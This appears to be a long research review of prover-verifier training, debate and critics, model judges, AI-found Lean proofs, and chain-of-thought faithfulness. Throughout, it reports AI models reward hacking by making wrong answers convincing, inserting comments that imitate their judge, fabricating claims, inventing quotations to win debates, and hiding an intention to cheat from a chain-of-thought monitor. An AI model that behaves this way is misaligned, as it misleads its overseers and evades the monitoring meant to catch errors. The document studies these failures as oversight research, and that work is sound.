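Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training program cut the reading models' passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models received none of the passage.

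The prover couldn't learn to answer correctly without the text (Δp was close to 0), and the reward model had little basis for preferring a right answer to a wrong one (t − f was close to 0). Accuracy and honest argument could therefore add little to the reward, and almost the only way to raise it was to make arguments sound better.

Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with general preferences, using full passages, a newer model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. Their control experiment doesn't support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but that pattern did not recur. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the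 newer model or the added reasoning must explain at least part of why the reward hacking disappeared.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the training program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues responded that human evaluators realistically have limited information. Wen and colleagues' measurements of people's errors still stand. They show what can happen when a verifier can't check the answer, but are weaker evidence about ordinary training on human feedback. Chandna and colleagues accept that such training can reward models for misleading people, and question only how strong the effect is.

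### Newer results with model judges

The evidence from model judges is now stronger. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math problems, judge its own answers, and train on its preferences between them. Over two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without reasoning first.

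The numbers fit the condition for deception. At the start, the model's answers were correct 21% of the time (p = 0.21), and the judge accepted 96% of correct answers (t = 0.96) and 65% of wrong ones (f = 0.65). Making wrong answers more convincing could have raised the acceptance rate by up to 28 points, while making correct answers easier to accept could have added less than one point, because the judge already accepted nearly all of them. When Zhou trained the model on ground-truth labels instead, its accuracy rose by only three points, which would have added about one point to acceptance.

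The judge here was the prover itself, but the wrong answers also fooled models that had no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the prover) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

Using the panel's verdict as the reward made matters worse. The panel came to accept 73% of the wrong answers, and Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85%.

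The effect was much smaller when the model could reason before answering. Its accuracy was then high, and the acceptance rate exceeded it by only 9 to 13 points. The effect also appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model. But it did appear in programming, with no restriction on reasoning. When a small model judged its own programs and picked its favourite out of 16, the chosen programs were hardly better than average, yet the acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 59 points, compared with 20 points for a single attempt.

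A larger experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a prover of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with verdicts from a smaller, weaker judge, Flash Lite, as the only measure of correctness. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The prover learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy peaked lower and fell rapidly when the team made the prover write short numbered steps, a format that might seem easier to check.

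A model can mislead its judge without recognising that its claims are false. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested models during reinforcement learning for persuasion by asking them whether claims they had fabricated were true. As training went on, the fabrications became more obvious, yet the models became worse at recognising them. Asking a prover whether its argument is honest may therefore be of little use.

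### Rewarding convincingness alone

Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar collapse in 2024, in the variant of their experiment that rewarded the prover only on the verifier's score. A wrong solution therefore earned as much as a correct one with the same score. They trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the whole round to the verifier's training data.

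In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to collapse, although this trend sometimes reversed with the verifier 1/1,000 the prover's size. With larger verifiers, the prover also reached a higher accuracy before declining. This suggests that a better verifier's acceptance can remain a useful reward for longer, but that the prover eventually learns to exploit the verifier unless training stops first or the verifier becomes robust enough.

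When Kirchner and colleagues tried another attack, training provers specifically to write wrong solutions, verifiers from later rounds were only sometimes harder to fool. Retraining the verifier on its past mistakes lowers f, but the verifier can learn to reject the latest trick without giving clearer solutions a higher score. Apart from the pilot study's flaws, this might be why it found no gain in legibility for people.

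### Ground-truth labels

Labels offer the most direct protection, because they let developers reward every correct solution more than any wrong one. The control experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Zhou support this. In Zhou's, training on labels raised accuracy slightly and left the judge's acceptance rate almost unchanged.

People most need a verifier when no label exists. If every question had a label, developers could reward correct answers directly and would need a verifier only to make the solutions legible. Even the variant that rewarded convincingness alone used labels to train the verifier and to decide when to end each round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that, without labels, a verifier might have to rely on signals such as the consistency of a model's answers. But consistency is weak protection if the model repeats the same mistake.

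Developers could test whether training on labeled subjects also protects unlabeled ones by hiding one subject's labels during training, then using them to measure how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions in that subject. A low rate would be encouraging, but the protection could still fail on questions harder than any with a known answer.

### Making the verifier answer first

Zhou's remedy, which needs no labels, is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the prover's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the answer before accepting barely helped, and it still accepted 72%. In a version used as a training reward, the judge solved the problem without seeing the prover's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

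This works only if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems when allowed to reason. In the programming experiment, the same rule helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one worse, because most of its own programs were wrong. The answers must also be easy to compare, which rules out essays and most proofs.

The remedy also turns the judge into an answer-only verifier, so it prevents deception by giving up the pressure toward clear reasoning.

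### Sneaky provers as a source of hard examples

A verifier can instead learn from solutions designed to deceive it, as OpenAI's did from the sneaky prover's solutions. These are more informative than random mistakes because the current verifier rates them highly. But they cover only the attacks found during training, and sneaky training also needs labels to check whether a sneaky solution is wrong.

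Mistakes a model makes on purpose may also differ from those that arise when it seeks approval. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on two models. One had been trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger, and earlier researchers had used a probe to detect those programs almost perfectly. The other had trained on the two easy tests, and on it the probe did little better than chance. A verifier reads text, not internal activity, so the result may not carry over, but it is still a reason to test verifiers on models that were not instructed to deceive.

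### More provers and more rounds

A verifier that can ask questions may catch a mistake that a single written solution hides. Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols in which the verifier hears from one or more provers:

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems an ideal verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Two, competing | One message each | MA, which is like NP but lets the verifier use randomness |
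| Debate | Two, competing | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | Two, questioned separately | Several rounds | NEXP, where certificates can be exponentially long |

The multi-prover version is the most powerful in theory because the provers can't communicate during questioning, so the verifier can cross-examine them, as police do with suspects in separate rooms. Hammond and Adam-Day also designed versions in which the verifier learns only whether the claim is true, which could make it harder to copy the prover's abilities.

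Their main experiment tested code checking. They took pairs of human-written solutions to programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one solution in each pair. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. They further trained both models for eight rounds on past conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

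Every protocol was more accurate than a verifier trained alone, and the two versions of the neural interactive proof improved accuracy the most, by about 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each protocol ten times on every problem and counted the problems on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. This measure is closer to soundness than average accuracy is. Most protocols did much better on it than the lone verifier, and the multi-prover version did best.

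Questioning helped, but some of the advantage came from a flaw in the training. The lone verifier and the debate verifier started out rejecting too many programs, and training only on correct verdicts made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true label during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the effect on the other protocols' average accuracy was small and mixed. Every protocol improved on the problems it had always got wrong, and debate did particularly well. The experiment also used no reinforcement learning, so the provers had far less opportunity to find the verifier's weaknesses than OpenAI's provers did.

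### One advocate or two

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their game resembles consultancy because the verifier never sees the helpful and sneaky solutions side by side.

Early experiments favoured debate when the judge could not read the source text. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged less accurately with a single consultant than with two debaters. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that language model judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In debate, however, making the debaters more persuasive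 improved the judges' accuracy. Persuasive skill may therefore help the judge if an opponent can respond, but reduce accuracy otherwise.

The comparison can be unfair to consultancy, because it forces the consultant to defend false answers half the time. Elasky and colleagues instead let the proposer argue for its own answer, with and without a critic. In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, it raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Removing the rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

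The largest of the newer trials with people is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing each side. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments:

| Judge and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
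|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement for people is encouraging but modest. The debate group started below chance, so some of its gain could have come from people abandoning wrong beliefs and guessing, and it finished only about eight points above chance. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant, but debate did not consistently help the weaker models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more consistent results on disputed factual claims, where debate did better than consultancy with all five types of judge.

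Debate also depends on the debaters really opposing each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Rewarding each debater when the other loses discourages this within a single debate, but two copies of the same model may share a blind spot even without cooperating.

### Training against a critic

Most of these experiments measured debate without training the debaters to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team trained one model both to write solutions and to criticise them. If r is the share of the judge's votes that accepted a solution, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r, before any penalties for length or format. The judge stayed fixed, and neither role was given labels.

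| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Ground-truth labels | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on labels. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Without labels, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training. Even when the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, training soon led it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly.

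The critic could also deceive the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against a weakened judge, the critic still invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. The team concluded that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The team also describes a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

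The judge was instructed to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound, which may have made its task harder than necessary. Even after a critic exposed a bad step, the answer might still be correct, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself to find out.

The team also trained a critic with labels, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the true verdict on fixed solutions, but progress was slow. When they rewarded it only for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately. The critic could therefore recognise mistakes, but it had difficulty learning how to persuade a weaker judge that it was right.

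## Checkable solutions, understanding and the model's actual reasoning

The training succeeds when a verifier too weak to solve a problem accepts the prover's correct solutions and rejects its incorrect ones. That doesn't guarantee that a person reading a solution can judge the answer for themselves, learn why it is right, or find out how the model arrived at it.

### Four properties of a justification

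A justification is checkable if a given verifier can use it to tell whether the answer is correct, and legible if people can. It gives understanding if readers learn why the answer is right and can use the idea elsewhere. It is faithful if it reports what led the model to the answer.

| Justification | Checkable | Legible | Gives understanding | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof of 17 million lines | Yes, by a proof-checking program | No | Not by itself | Can't tell |
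| 8051 = 83 × 97 | Yes, by anyone who can multiply | Yes | Very little | Can't tell |
| 8051 = 90² − 7² = 83 × 97 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can't tell |
| Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, carrying the 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The hint says C, so I chose C" | No | No | No | Yes |

The two factorisations differ only in what a reader learns from them. A reader can confirm 83 × 97 without learning anything about other numbers, but seeing the two squares also shows them how to factor 9991, which is 100² − 3², or 97 × 103.

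The last row is an invented example, modelled on the experiments in which language models took their answers from hints. It accurately describes where the answer came from and anyone can read it, but it gives the reader no way to tell whether C is right.

### Proofs that only a program can check

Formal proofs are the extreme case of checkability without legibility. In Lean, a programming language for writing them, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The kernel doesn't search for proofs and can't tell from a theorem's statement whether it's true. It relies entirely on the justification, so premise 1 holds for it completely.

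Language models can now satisfy this verifier on very hard problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, and this governs how closely mathematicians can predict the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later on four grounds:

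- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of those checkers went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line a second, 40 hours a week, would need more than two years to read it.

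This verifier also comes closer to full soundness than any language model. Because ordinary checkers contain bugs, two of the checkers have their own formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, which would be reward hacking against a formal verifier. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, had not seen an agent attempt this unless asked to.

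Even a perfect checker certifies only the formal statement it receives. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translating it into Lean wrote "some" instead of "every", Lean would accept 2 + 2 = 4 as a proof. Idrissi (2026) stresses in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that a person must therefore still check that the formal statement expresses the intended mathematical claim.

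Checking that the formal statement matched the original problem was easy for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed. It was harder for the results OpenAI had released on 6 October, which covered 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of them. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

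### How mathematicians received the proofs

Many of the complaints about these proofs accept that they are correct. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann Hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge published no version in ordinary mathematical prose. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that such a version would be about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge expects most of it to prove unnecessary.

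Some critics think a proof like this fails at its main purpose, which is to give people understanding. The idea is older than AI. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not only theorems. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) goes further and defines a proof as something that people can share and follow and that gives them understanding. Alpöge's 17 million lines are not a proof by that definition, but the definition gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

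DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to releasing proofs in bulk. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that hundreds of unreadable manuscripts use up the limited attention this takes. A Lean certificate weakens part of this objection, since it lets mathematicians confirm a result without reading the proof. But understanding the proof still takes as much attention, and more than half of OpenAI's results had no complete certificate.

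Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, comes closest to the terms of prover-verifier training. He takes from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes the idea that deduction is a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists belief unless the argument compels it. He argues that Lean mechanises the skeptic. He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this belief an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. The point is fair, though it also applies to most theorems that mathematicians cite without having worked through the proofs.

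Others defend the value of knowing that a result is true. Idrissi, writing just before OpenAI's release, said that such knowledge can matter enormously even if the proof gives no insight, though he would still consider the work unfinished until he understood why the result is true. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that almost no human had yet understood any of OpenAI's proofs. He wants human understanding to remain central, partly because people who understand the ideas could find new uses for them. But he rejects the view that AI companies should leave open problems to mathematicians, because he sees no argument that this would benefit the public.

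It also isn't clear that the proofs lack ideas. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human author of one of OpenAI's proofs would have earned "an instant Fields Medal". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions deeply creative. In the same collection, Henry Wilton says the write-ups varied wildly in quality and expects that checking and digesting them will take months.

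The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had a similar experience with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked toward for years. In messages that Aaronson published, she said the paper was impossible to read without AI help and full of irrelevant citations, but that it introduced a completely new construction and there was a lot to learn from it. To find out what one component of the proof achieved, she needed a second model, OpenAI's Astra, to piece together claims from all over the paper.

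Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an opaque proof may have an equivalent that people could understand. One measure of comprehensibility he proposes is the proof's length when it can use a shared library of definitions and theorems. A single definition could then replace a pattern of reasoning that occurs fifty times. A program could try to minimise this length, although a very short proof can also be cryptic, and Letovsky allows that other criteria may matter.

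Explanations of the Riemann proof began to appear almost at once. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), a guide first published the day the proof was released, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how far a certain sum over the primes can rise above its expected value. The next step shows that a zero too far to one side of the line named in the hypothesis would break that limit. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the other side.

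On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A day later, Holtz (2026) published a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, based on one mathematician's simplification and another's exposition. It does not derive one arithmetic bound, and the guide also locates the difficulty in the arithmetic. People could therefore outline the argument within days, but could not yet explain its hardest part in a short account.

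### Why Lean doesn't reward clarity

A verifier can depend completely on the justification and still not encourage a readable one. In the illustrative model of the prover's incentives, the reward for clarity is (1 − a)(c − o). Lean never settles the answer alone, so a = 0 and the first factor is as large as possible. But Lean accepts every valid formal proof, however tangled. If "clear" means clear to people, Lean's chances of accepting clear and opaque proofs, c and o, are both 1, so the reward for clarity is zero.

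Lean rewards leaving out no logical step, but other verifiers reward other habits. OpenAI's small model gave higher scores to solutions that restated each quantity before using it. DeepSeek's proof grader took off half a point for omitted details. A person with 45 seconds to judge a solution would presumably favour a short one over a complete one.

So the nature of the verifier decides what kind of checkable reasoning results. Pressure to be checkable makes reasoning legible to people only where the verifier has trouble with the same things that people do. A small language model loses track of long arguments, as people do, which may be why OpenAI's training helped human readers. Lean never loses track, so a proof written for it can be of any length. (The proofs of October and November show only what Lean accepts. How far training on Lean's verdicts shaped the models' style is a separate question.)

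### Separating the solver from the explainer

Mathematicians are now explaining proofs after a machine has found them. Kim and Lee build the same division of labour into training, as a remedy for the legibility tax. Their method uses four roles:

- The solver answers the problem. Training rewards it only for correct final answers, and it then stays fixed.
- The translator reads the solver's solution and rewrites it in a form that is easy to check.
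- The sneaky translator also receives the correct answer, and writes a convincing solution that ends in a different one.
- The verifier scores each rewritten solution between 0 and 1, without seeing the correct answer.

The translator fits its role if its final answer matches the solver's, and the sneaky translator fits its role if its final answer is wrong. In the theory, as in Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, fitting the role takes priority over the verifier's score.

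Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the three trained players are in equilibrium if and only if:

- the translator's answer always matches the solver's;
- the translator's solution scores 1 whenever its answer is correct;
- every solution with an incorrect answer scores 0.

Most of the proof follows Kirchner and colleagues' argument, but it has to cover one new case, where the solver is wrong. The translator must then defend a wrong answer, which makes it a second attacker, and a sound verifier scores its solution 0. If the translator switched to the correct answer, it would no longer match the solver and would earn even less. In equilibrium, it presents the solver's mistake and the verifier rejects it, as a user would want. Like the earlier theorem, the result also covers a verifier that knows every answer.

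The formula used in training is different. Let v′ be a translation's score relative to the others in its group, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rewards are:

- −2 if the translation doesn't fit its role
- −2 if it fits but v′ is 0 or below
- v′ if it fits and v′ is above 0, except that the ordinary translator gets −v′ when the solver's answer is wrong

The exception penalises the translator for making the solver's mistakes persuasive, but too weakly to discourage this consistently. Each group has four translations, so v′ can't exceed about 1.73. The most convincing version of a wrong answer therefore earns at least −1.73, while an unconvincing version earns −2. The translator earns the most from a version that scores just above average.

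Kim and Lee trained their models for eight rounds on 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models. On 1,024 new problems, the translator scored 56.9%, almost matching the solver's 57.0%, while the prover trained in the ordinary game scored only 22.3%.

The translator's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator could match the solver's accuracy by copying, and the two answers did match 99.8% of the time. The more important test is whether the translations are easier to check. Without a human study, the only measured sign of progress is that the sneaky translator took longer to convince the verifier in the second round than in the first.

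Their library example is discouraging on this point. The translation included the final addition before training but omitted it after eight rounds, even though the translator was prompted to include every step and make no logical leaps. If the verifier could do the sum itself, writing it out would not have increased the translator's reward.

A separate translator may not be necessary. If the prover in the ordinary game could reason privately before writing its solution, and its accuracy then rose to about 57%, a single model could do both jobs.

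### What "faithful" means here

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the sense of the four properties. If the solver got 168 from a hint in the question and the translator then wrote a correct derivation, the translation would be faithful by their definition even though it left out the hint. The prompt includes an instruction to use the solver's exact reasoning, but the reward does not depend on whether the translator follows it.

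Even the solver's own text may leave out what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are old, and a model can more easily leave out a hint on a multiple-choice question than a long calculation that it can't do without writing it out.

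### Whether to train the working or only a translation

Researchers who want readable reasoning from a model can push for readability in the text it writes while solving the problem, or only in a translation written afterwards, and each choice has drawbacks.

Training a model on a verifier's score of its working can reduce accuracy, as it did in OpenAI's experiment and, by a few points, in Sivakumaran and colleagues'. It can also teach the model to hide its reasons. Suppose a prover writes two solutions that both take their answer from a hint, but only one mentions the hint. If the verifier scores that one lower, the update makes the other more likely, and the prover learns to use the hint without mentioning it.

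Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) observed this at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, and penalised it when a second model found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its chain of thought no longer revealed its intention to cheat. A legibility reward differs from this penalty because it depends on how easy the reasoning is to check, but the same danger arises whenever an honest account of how the model reached a solution would make that solution less convincing.

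Training only a translation avoids this, because nobody rewards the reasoning for how it looks. But then nobody may read the reasoning, and it can become less legible. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 models and found that training on outcomes often led to partly illegible reasoning followed by a readable answer. Accuracy fell by about half when a model could use only the legible parts, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it answer. Yet among repeated attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were no more accurate. If illegibility doesn't improve accuracy, it should be possible to remove some of it with little loss.

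A third approach rewards reasoning for being useful instead of for looking convincing. Lee and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reasoning helps another model reach the right answer, which turns something like Roytburg and colleagues' transfer utility into a training signal. A confident but empty argument earns little reward because it gives the second model little help. However, the reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would help another model add 36 and 59, even though Claude didn't do the sum that way.

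The better choice depends on how good the final check is. If a sound verifier such as Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true however the model found it, and a translation for human readers can come later. Where the check is imperfect, as with advice or a long research report, the model's working is extra evidence about whether to trust the answer. For example, it may show that the model relied on a hint, in which case the model may fail on the next question, which has none. This favours rewarding the model only for the translation, and reading the working without basing rewards on it. The working will be somewhat less legible as a result, but it will stay informative.

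The split would be safer if the translation had to follow the solver's working. Researchers could test whether it does by changing one step of the solution, such as replacing 3 × 42 with 42 + 84, and checking whether the translation changes to match. Both versions would have the same final answer, so Kim and Lee's measure could not detect a translator that ignored the change.
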